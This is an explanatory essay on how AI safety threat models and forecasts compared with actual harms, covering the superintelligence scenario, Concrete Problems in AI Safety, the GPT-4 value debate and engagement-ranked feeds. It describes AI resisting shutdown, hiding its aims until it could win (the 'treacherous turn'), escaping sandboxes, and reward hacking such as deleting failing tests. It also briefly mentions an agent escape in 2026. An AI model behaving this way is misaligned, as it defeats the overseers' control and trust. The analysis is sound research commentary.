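# How AI safety forecasts missed the harms that came: six cases, and the methods meant to widen foresight

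## What a threat model is and how a forecast can miss

AI safety researchers try to predict how artificial intelligence might cause harm, and they have left a long written record of their predictions. Some harms happened roughly as they described. Others happened in a way, at a time or to people that the record had left out, and some widely predicted harms have not happened.

A threat model is a stated account of who or what could cause harm, by what route, to whom, and under what conditions. The term comes from security work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains it in *Your Security Plan* with the example of a house. The householder asks what is worth protecting (passports, jewellery, photos), from whom (burglars, but also roommates and guests), how likely a loss is, and how bad it would be. "A burglar climbs through the back window while the family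 is on holiday and takes the passports" is a complete threat model. EFF distinguishes the threat from the risk, which is the chance that the threat comes true. A building might collapse in San Francisco or in Stockholm, but the risk is far greater in San Francisco, where earthquakes are common.

A language model is an AI trained to predict text and then trained further to answer, converse or act. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. An agent is a language model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. One alignment failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or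 testing without doing the intended task.

Suppose a company tells an agent to repair its payroll program until it passes every test. The agent deletes the tests that fail. Nobody reads the change, and the next month some staff get the wrong pay. The cause is the agent, the route is reward hacking, the victims are the staff, and the condition is that nobody checked the change.

The word "threat" fits that story awkwardly because no one in it means any harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as working out how various "threat actors" might use advanced AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers the term "risk modeling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The broader sense of "threat model", which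 doesn't require a threat actor, is the useful one here because several of the harms that surprised people had none.

Researchers also disagree about how much a threat model should contain. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, asks for a development model of how people come to build the powerful system and a risk model of how that system then leads to catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for a causal chain from hazard to harm and an estimate of each chain's likelihood and severity. The estimates are the weak part of this approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reviews five bodies of work that might supply them, including safety engineering and cybersecurity, and finds none sufficient alone. For checking predictions, a threat model becomes a forecast once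 its author says when the harm will come or how probable it is.

### Failure of imagination

People often explain a missed harm as a "failure of imagination". The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), used the phrase for one of two ways forecasters go wrong. The other is a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't allow that they might exist. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical make-up of the stars. The spectroscope proved Comte wrong, but Clarke did not blame him, because nobody could have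 imagined the instrument.

In a later talk, Clarke applied the phrase to a more ordinary case, a British post office engineer who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had "plenty of messenger boys". The telephone already existed, but the engineer could not picture how people would live with it. Most AI harms that forecasters missed resemble this case more than that of the spectroscope.

Also in 1962, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, a study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. He argued that the US government was expecting an attack, but had thought so hard about a few "obvious" Japanese moves that it did not hedge against the one Japan chose. He wrote that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they have not studied looks strange and therefore unlikely, so they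 don't study it. He called the result a "poverty of expectations". More effort could have remedied this, since the planners of 1941 could have studied the possibility of an attack on Hawaii, but it would not have given Comte the spectroscope.

The 9/11 Commission listed imagination first among four kinds of failure, followed by policy, capabilities and management. But its chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* also describes a suicide hijacking as "imaginable, and imagined", by several agencies, which complicates the label. Nobody carried the idea through the routine that intelligence services had developed after Pearl Harbor: work out how the attack might happen, choose telltale signs, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences. The commissioners believed that a team playing the attacker would soon have noticed that the plotters needed someone able to fly a large jet, and flight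 schools would then have been a place to watch.

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) applied Clarke's phrase to AI. That year NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to state the possible harms of their work. The three researchers read the statements in 35 accepted papers that were already online. The papers' authors often took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harm" to mean war or mass disaster. They attributed bad intentions to users, never to developers. Some considered theoretical work exempt. The people they overlooked were often disadvantaged, typically members of minority groups. Boyarskaya and colleagues urge researchers to also consider people who neither build nor use a system, such as academics whom students rate on a website. As an example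 of drift in use, they note that developers first built general sentiment classifiers to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

The sample was small, at thirty-five papers, and the researchers made no counts and did not check which harms occurred. They call the link between these habits and missed harms a conjecture. It is more testable than "people lacked imagination" because it predicts that the gaps will be among harms to disadvantaged groups and harms too small to count as disasters.

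### Five kinds of miss

"Failure of imagination" is too broad a label to help compare cases. A forecast can miss in at least five ways, and the September 11 attacks illustrate most of them, because different agencies failed to foresee the attacks in different ways.

1. The forecaster never described the harm. A commission under Vice President Al Gore reported on aviation security after an airliner crashed in 1996. It canvassed the available experts and did not mention suicide hijackings.
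2. The forecaster described the harm but ranked it low. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios, then judged it unlikely, on the ground that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners.
3. The forecaster foresaw the behaviour but not its victim or its route. The command that defends North American airspace had planned for hijacked aircraft used as weapons, but only for aircraft arriving from overseas, which would leave time to intercept them. The hijackers of 2001 took off from American airports.
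4. The forecaster foresaw the event at the wrong time. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978.
5. The forecaster predicted a harm that did not come. In December 1998 President Clinton's daily intelligence briefing reported a plan by Osama bin Laden to hijack a plane and trade the passengers for prisoners. No such hijacking followed.

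Each kind of miss needs a different fix. More brainstorming might have helped the Gore Commission, but it would not have helped the aviation analysts, who had already written down the right idea and needed a better reason for ranking it.

The boundaries also depend on how much detail a scorer demands. A 1995 National Intelligence Estimate warned of terrorist attacks inside the United States and named civil aviation, the White House, the Capitol and Wall Street among the vulnerable points. That counts as a hit unless the scorer also requires the forecast to identify the route.

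### Coverage and false alarms

Two measures make such judgements comparable. Coverage is the share of actual harms that an earlier list of threats had named. A false alarm is a forecast harm that did not occur at the predicted scale within the predicted period.

An invented case shows how they conflict. A town library installs a chatbot in January. By December it has caused five harms: it has given wrong closing times, made up book titles that readers came in to borrow, written abuse when pranksters asked for it, revealed one borrower's loans, and recommended unsuitable books to children. Three staff members had each written a list of threats for the year.

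| Threats on the list | Of the five harms, how many it named | Coverage | False alarms | False alarms as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 40% | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 80% | 8 | 67% |
| 40 | 5 | 100% | 35 | 88% |

Adding a threat to a list can never lower its coverage, because coverage is the share of the harms that occurred that the list named. But each added threat that doesn't occur is another false alarm, and because people tend to list the likeliest threats first, most later entries don't occur. Anyone can get perfect coverage with a long enough list, or with a single entry vague enough to fit every harm, such as "the chatbot upsets someone". A more skilled forecast names more of the real harms than others of the same length and level of detail.

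False alarms do harm too. Schelling's causes of surprise included an alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. Richard Clarke, who led counterterrorism work at the White House before 2001, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of threat warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. But short lists are risky too, because readers seldom notice what is missing from them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found this in 1978 with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a machine can fail.

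Some false alarms come from sound forecasts. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred threats a 5 per cent chance should expect about 95 of them not to happen. A warning can also prevent the harm it describes, and in the record a prevented harm looks the same as one that would never have happened.

### Hindsight and the rules of fair scoring

Anyone who scores old forecasts knows how things turned out, and that knowledge distorts the scoring. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the size of this distortion in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He later recalled in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced the work.

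His volunteers read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They gave probabilities for four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four were told something false. Readers who were told no ending gave a British victory 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. That was the widest gap in the study, but readers gave the reported ending a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They did so even when it was false. Readers told of a Gurkha victory, which never happened, gave that ending 38.4 per cent,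 compared with 21.3 per cent among readers told no ending.

Fischhoff accepted that learning an outcome can legitimately teach a person something about how likely it was, but he found that people could not set that knowledge aside. When he asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still rated the reported ending's probability 9.2 points too high. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Readers who believed the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

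Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one success, in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. A separate study of memory, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found average estimates of about 61 per cent in hindsight against 50 per cent in foresight, close to the gap found in 1975. The direction of the effect seems well enough established to justify guarding against it, though its size in any one case is unknown.

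Hindsight can make a forecaster look better or worse than they were. According to the 9/11 Commission, American intelligence received word in August 1998 of a Libyan plot to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. The report now looks like a prediction of the September 11 attacks, but it was uncorroborated at the time and named the wrong people.

Scoring a forecast fairly therefore requires a date for the forecast, a date for the event, and an author who stood by the forecast. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced old AI predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found how often the famous examples fall short. *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, and writers often mock him for it. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first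 name wrong, calling him Ronald. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

Good's guesses are easier to score because he published them under his own name and kept revising them. In 1959 he estimated that a useful artificial brain was twenty years away, within a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between roughly 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

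### Who the forecasters were

Good's successors are the oldest of three groups whose predictions can be checked in this way. They theorized about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Many were philosophers and futurists. They reasoned about machines that did not yet exist, and the victim in their threat models was usually humanity as a whole.

Machine-learning safety researchers such as Shah study how training goes wrong in real systems, for example through reward hacking, and ask what the same faults would do in stronger systems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes the shift from the theorists' speculation to this kind of research.

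Researchers on AI ethics and misuse start with people. Ethics researchers, such as Boyarskaya and colleagues, ask whom a system already in use treats badly, while misuse researchers ask what a criminal, a propagandist or a hostile state would do with it.

The groups overlap, and no one has counted their members, but the early forecasters were a narrow set. About 70 per cent of the dated AI predictions that Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Agreement among people who read and talk to one another is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, and if one of them overlooked a harm, the others probably did too.

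## The superintelligence scenario of 2000–2016

Between about 2000 and 2016, a small group of writers developed a threat model in which a single AI escapes human control and destroys or permanently overpowers humanity. Three texts contain most of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) for a book on global catastrophes. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, described the motives such an AI would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas into one scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, an article in the magazine Quillette, credits Bostrom's book more than any other with moving concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious".

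None of the three gave a date for the catastrophe, so the fact that it hasn't happened yet doesn't make their warnings false alarms. A fair test has to examine the earlier steps in the scenario.

### How the scenario runs

The scenario starts with programmers who give a machine a goal, which can be as harmless as winning at chess (Omohundro's example) or "make the project's sponsor happy" (Bostrom's). Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, listed in the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, holds that a machine's intelligence does little to determine its final goals, so a brilliant machine could keep a trivial one. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the program doesn't work the way its designers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which it works but they have built the wrong thing.

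The next step in the scenario is that the AI improves itself. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recounts I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that an AI past some threshold could make itself smarter, then use that added intelligence to find more improvements, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argued that people have learned a great deal in ten thousand years but still think with much the same brains, while an AI could rewrite even the functions that do the rewriting. He thought a sudden jump in intelligence was the most likely outcome and compared it to a nuclear pile going critical.

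Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system, even a chess machine, a reason to improve itself, because faster algorithms help with everything it does afterwards. In his *AGI-08 Talk* on the paper, he imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A self-improving system would look for such faults in itself and remove them. According to a theorem in economics, a system without them behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function, a numerical score of how desirable each outcome is.

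The other drives follow from that. The system would guard its utility function, because a machine that loves books would, if altered to burn them, work against what it now values. It would resist being switched off, because a chess robot can't play once it is off. It would gather energy, matter and computers, because more of them help with almost any goal. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

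A weak machine that openly fought its makers would lose, so Bostrom expected it to cooperate until it was strong enough to win. He called this change the "treacherous turn". The AI need not plan it from the start. An AI meant to make its sponsor happy, for example, at first gives helpful answers and makes money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom also described an AI that doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal. It might even break down in some reassuring way so that the engineers trust the next one more. That case fits poorly with Omohundro's claim that AIs will protect themselves.

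In this scenario, the AI's makers test it in a sandbox, a computer system sealed off from the outside world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, describes the AI making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping if it needs to. Hacking and social manipulation are among the six "superpowers" that could help it. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization.

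These abilities give the AI a decisive advantage, so no one can stop it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules by courier and has working nanotechnology in about a week. People would die because the AI would use their atoms for something else.

Critics attacked this last step early. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that a large increase in brain size before humans appeared had not brought a comparable increase in power. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. In an exchange published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could suddenly pull so far ahead of everyone else.

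### The world around the machine

Nobody can check claims about a superintelligence until one exists. But the writers also made assumptions about the years before it, such as who would build it and where they would keep it. Those assumptions can now be partly checked, because some of those years have passed.

Yudkowsky planned mainly for a world in which one team's success or failure with the first AI to cross a threshold decides the outcome. He added that if no sharp jump came, people could switch to making most AIs safe. So far, events have fit this fallback better. Since 2020, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese companies have released models of roughly similar ability, often within months of one another, and none has pulled far ahead. He was right to expect a small number of builders, because few organizations can afford to train the strongest models.

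Some readers also expected secrecy. One member of the reading group argued in 2014 that a country could build superintelligent AI in secret, because it needed only some computers and researchers and could hide them in a basement. Training a leading model now takes data centres that satellites can photograph, and companies announce each new model. But they test and use models internally before releasing them, so outsiders see each one late.

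The assumption that AI would be confined has aged worst. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, recalls that early debates included a whole step about whether an AI could escape and reach the internet. Companies instead connected their models to the internet themselves, because customers would pay for it. The essay's author knew of nobody who had highlighted this possibility. Kaj Sotala replied that he and Roman Yampolskiy had written in 2015 about the financial incentive to deploy ever more capable systems, and that a diagram he published in 2018 showed escape as only one of several ways an AI could get out of confinement. Another reader had bought the book with the diagram but never reached it, because it was in chapter 22. The forecast had been published, but it had little influence on how people pictured the danger. Confinement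 still matters during testing, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

The writers usually imagined an AI whose goal somebody had written down. Nobody writes a utility function for a language model; its behaviour comes from training. Omohundro allowed that early systems might hold their goals implicitly in an algorithm, but he expected them to make those goals explicit later. Yudkowsky came closer in one respect, warning that AI might arise through an accumulation of working algorithms whose makers had no deep understanding of the whole, which is a fair description of how companies build language models. Yet in the same chapter he compared early researchers' faith in neural networks, the kind of system that language models are, to alchemy.

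Bostrom described years of public AI use before the dangerous stage. In his story, specialized AI drives trains, cars and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires on civilians, and people call for regulation. As the machines improve, accidents fall, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Meanwhile, a research group tests a general AI in a sandbox, with excellent results, and the public doesn't encounter it until it is too late.

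Events diverged from the scenario after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Quillette classes it as an "oracle", Bostrom's term for a system that answers questions. A year later OpenAI let users connect custom versions to outside actions, which made them "genies" in his terms. The public was therefore using flawed general systems while they were still fairly weak. This gave safety researchers something Bostrom's characters never had, years of evidence about real failures. It also exposed people to harms that don't require a superintelligence, which the scenario barely covered.

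### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and four colleagues (2016) brought the subject closer to machines that people could test. They wrote that talk of superintelligent agents could become unnecessarily speculative, and proposed to study accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful, unexpected results. They described five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

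| Problem | What the robot might do | Later harms of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | Agents that damage files or other systems while finishing a task |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | Feeds that chase clicks, sycophancy, agents that cheat on tests |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because it can't keep asking the owners | Wrong or flattering answers that human raters approve |
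| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out methods | Little so far, since language models learn mostly from text and simulated tasks |
| Distributional shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Some jailbreaks, where an unusual input falls outside what safety training covered |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has held up well as a list of accidents. They require neither superintelligence nor hidden motives, and reward hacking alone covers several of the harms that followed. The list does not cover people who set out to do damage, such as propagandists or attackers who hide instructions in a web page. Amodei and colleagues chose this scope, and said they were leaving security, privacy, fairness and economics to others.

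"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) made a more questionable judgement within its scope when it stated that systems which only output a recommendation to human users typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", compared with systems that control things directly, such as industrial machinery. The claim was hedged, and it is reasonable if harm means a broken machine or an injured worker. But several of the harms that people now worry about most came from systems that only tell people things, such as feeds that rank videos and chatbots that give advice.

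The paper also explains why the vase is hard to protect. Designers can penalize the robot for breaking a vase, but they can't list everything it might break. They could instead penalize all change, by subtracting from the robot's reward an amount that grows with the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the office's current state *s*ᵢ and its starting state *s*₀. But a robot trained this way would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything.

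A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

Another idea is to penalize an agent's influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. It measures how precisely the agent's actions can control what happens next, but not the size of the effect. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. Each of these attempts fails on something any human cleaner would understand, so it mattered when machines appeared that seemed to understand it too.

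### Did language models solve the problem of describing values?

Yudkowsky had made a similar point with a story about a wish. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. A genie that grants exactly this might hurl her out of the building. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things you didn't think to mention.

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, should change MIRI's view of such stories. When asked whether an outcome was good or bad, the model usually answered as a sensible person would. It also tended to do what people meant even when they worded a request loosely.

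Barnett separated three tasks: getting an AI to understand human values, obtaining a function that people can consult and that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad, and getting an AI to pursue the outcomes it rates as good. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to manage the first. But he claimed that MIRI had also said the second would be hard, and that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

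Yudkowsky rejected this reading of his work. He said he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made them harder to put into an AI's preferences, as distinct from its picture of the world. He also did not want a superintelligence to be controlled by what a language model had learned about morality. He would rather give it goals like having little impact or accepting correction, which he thought people say little about in ordinary conversation.

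Nate Soares, also of MIRI, recalled that people had always expected an AI to learn about values by reading and watching humans. The hard part, he said, was "making it care". Their colleague Rob Bensinger said the main problem was aiming a superintelligence at any chosen goal. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, before it matched people at science in general. Another reply in MIRI's defence was that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, but this would not solve the problem.

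Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand people, which was the claim they were rebutting. He also took Bensinger's older slogan, "The genie knows but doesn't care", to describe an AI that cares intensely about the goal its programmers gave it and ignores what they meant by it. On that reading, the slogan was itself a warning about badly specified goals.

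The older texts contain evidence for both sides. MIRI's technical agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's intentions in full, even for simple tasks. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room, and said it was "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. These passages support Barnett because they show that MIRI did present specifying what we want as a serious difficulty.

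The same agenda states that an AI clever enough to work out our intentions might not want to follow them. It compares this to people, who know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. MIRI therefore drew the distinction between understanding intentions and following them before GPT-4, rather than inventing it afterwards to rescue its theory. Bostrom's story of the sponsor contains both problems, a badly worded goal and an AI that pursues it even though the sponsor would hate the result.

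Barnett therefore seems right about the history. One of two announced difficulties turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, and it eased long before superintelligence, contrary to MIRI's expectation. It is less clear how much safer this makes anyone. A model that judges ordinary cases well may still rate something terrible highly when a far stronger system searches for whatever scores best. Training on human ratings already produces a mild version of this problem, because it also rewards sycophancy. GPT-4's good sense in conversation does not show how well its judgment would hold up against such a search, and neither side had a test of that.

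### What can be tested so far

Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, and none tries to stop its owner from closing it. This doesn't refute Omohundro's prediction about a chess robot, because he was describing systems that can foresee the effects of their own actions in the world, and a chess program evaluates only positions on the board. The forecast is very hard to score because he limited it to "sufficiently powerful" systems without saying how powerful that is, so a defender can dismiss any well-behaved machine as too weak.

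Concealment raises a similar difficulty. Barnett argued that language models are already general AIs and that their good behaviour is plainly not a strategy for gaining strength. This counts against the picture of a general AI that schemes from the beginning. It counts much less against a treacherous turn, because Bostrom predicted that a system would behave well until it had a real chance of winning. The prediction would be easier to test if researchers could reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings.

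Direct evidence has begun to arrive for the self-improvement step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that people increasingly use AI to help with AI research. Notes from a Harvard course, *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe models that help optimize designs, generate training data and automate research. Good's feedback loop has therefore started to form, and writers who took it seriously decades ago deserve credit.

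Yudkowsky imagined a program improving itself by rewriting its own code. At present the work involves whole companies, whose engineers use existing models to help build the next one, train it, and then use it to help build the one after that. Rival companies are doing the same, and Hanson's doubts about one project suddenly leaving everyone behind have held up so far.

Whether the loop could still run away depends partly on how long each round takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats as a neglected factor. Suppose every round doubles an AI's ability. If each takes a year, growth is exponential. If each round still takes a year but multiplies ability by more than the last, growth is faster than exponential, but ability stays finite at every date. Ability can grow without limit before a fixed date only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If they take twelve months, then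 six, then three and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Shortening them from a year to a half, a third and a quarter of a year is too slow, because the total time still grows without limit. The paper concludes that infinite growth in a finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Training runs and chip factories take time, so it will stay out of reach unless those delays shrink dramatically.

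Slower growth could still be enormous. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* judges that software progress is more likely than not to accelerate once AI does all of the research. It estimates that better software alone could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well programs use it) by about 13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion, before reaching physical limits. Forethought equates this to about four "GPT-sized" jumps in ability. Both estimates assume that people no longer do the research, which is not yet the case.

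Gradual progress in AI so far doesn't settle whether a sudden jump will come. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, returns to the nuclear comparison. As someone adds uranium to a pile, the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises smoothly from just below one to just above one. The reaction dies out below one and runs away above it. If AI research works like this, years of steady gains would look the same whether or not a threshold lay ahead. It would be more useful to measure whether each round of AI-assisted research brings the next one sooner, and by how much.

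## Recommender systems and the harms of ranking by engagement

A recommender system chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from far more than anyone could look at. Examples include Facebook's feed, YouTube's suggestions and TikTok's "For You" page. In 2016, when more than a billion people were using such systems every day, Amodei and colleagues judged that systems which only make recommendations had relatively little potential for harm. Critics have since blamed feeds for angrier politics, and in 2026 a jury found two companies liable for harming a young user's mental health.

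### How a feed ranks posts

Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, described how Facebook ranked posts. The software gathered the posts a user could see, collected signals about them, predicted how the user would respond to each, and turned the predictions into a score. Posts with higher scores appeared nearer the top.

Companies use "engagement" to mean users' responses, including clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. They rank by engagement largely because they can measure it immediately. As Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), a company can't tell whether one post will keep a user satisfied for years, but it soon learns whether the user commented. Ranking by engagement can go wrong in obvious ways. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and sexualized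 clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

Narayanan pieced together Facebook's formula from the company's own descriptions and leaked documents. It works roughly like this:

score = affinity × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …)

Each *p* is the probability that the user will take a certain action, such as liking the post. A machine-learning model estimates it from past behaviour. Each *w* is the number of points engineers have assigned to that action. Affinity is a multiplier that favours posts from people the user is close to.

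Suppose one of a user's friends posts a photo of a new baby, and another, equally close friend posts a furious complaint about a planned homeless shelter. At first, every action on a post earns one point. Then engineers decide that emoji reactions and comments show deeper interest, and give those more points.

| Action | Chance for the baby photo | Chance for the furious post | Old points | New points |
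|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 4% | 6% | 1 | 5 |
| Comment | 1% | 4% | 1 | 30 |
| **Score with old points** | **0.35** | **0.15** | | |
| **Score with new points** | **0.80** | **1.55** | | |

The furious post now ranks first because people argue in the comments, and each comment now counts as much as thirty likes. The system's predictions about the user have not changed, and nobody programmed it to favour anger.

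Facebook could push down a post it thought harmful by halving its score. In the example, halving gives 0.775, just low enough to put the baby post back on top. But *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion, so those posts would still rank first after their scores were halved.

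### What Facebook changed in 2018

Facebook actually used the new points in the example. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and it feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

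Time on the site did fall, and the decline in comments slowed. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the most divisive material was spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent.

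Facebook's data scientists largely blamed the extra weight given to reshares. In the spring of 2020, the company reduced a related boost for posts on civic and health topics. Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if it meant losing engagement, according to a memo by the manager who briefed him.

The angry-face emoji has the clearest history. From 2017 Facebook counted any emoji reaction as five likes. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. In 2019, Merrill and Oremus report, the company's researchers confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic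 violence and were as active as before.

These documents are good evidence of how ranking changed the feed, because Facebook made the comparisons for its own use, but they are weaker evidence of how the feed affected people. Some complaints also came from interested parties such as BuzzFeed, whose traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. A Facebook spokesman correctly told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before the company existed.

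Facebook's later changes did not clearly work either. By 2020 it had reduced the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this again rewarded divisive posts, though no leaked document confirms it or rules it out.

### Who described the harm first

Eli Pariser, an activist and writer, gave the best-known early warning in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He noticed that conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. He worried that personalization would leave each person in a separate world of information, unaware of what was missing.

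The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci came closer to the later complaint in a 2017 talk, *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*. She said that after she watched Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube for her research, the site began to play her white supremacist videos, each more extreme than the last. She argued that software built to keep people watching could do this without anyone at the company intending it.

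Neither warning has fully held up. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of Google search and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles. Other studies found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. But before Facebook's change, both writers had published complete threat models that described how the harm would happen and who would suffer it.

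AI safety researchers already had most of the ideas they needed to foresee these harms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* even used an advertising system as an example of a feedback loop, in which printing popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still. The example covers which adverts become popular, but not how they affect the people who read them. The central subject of the main superintelligence texts was a machine pursuing a badly chosen measure, which is the basic fault of a feed, but none of them treated a feed as a danger in itself.

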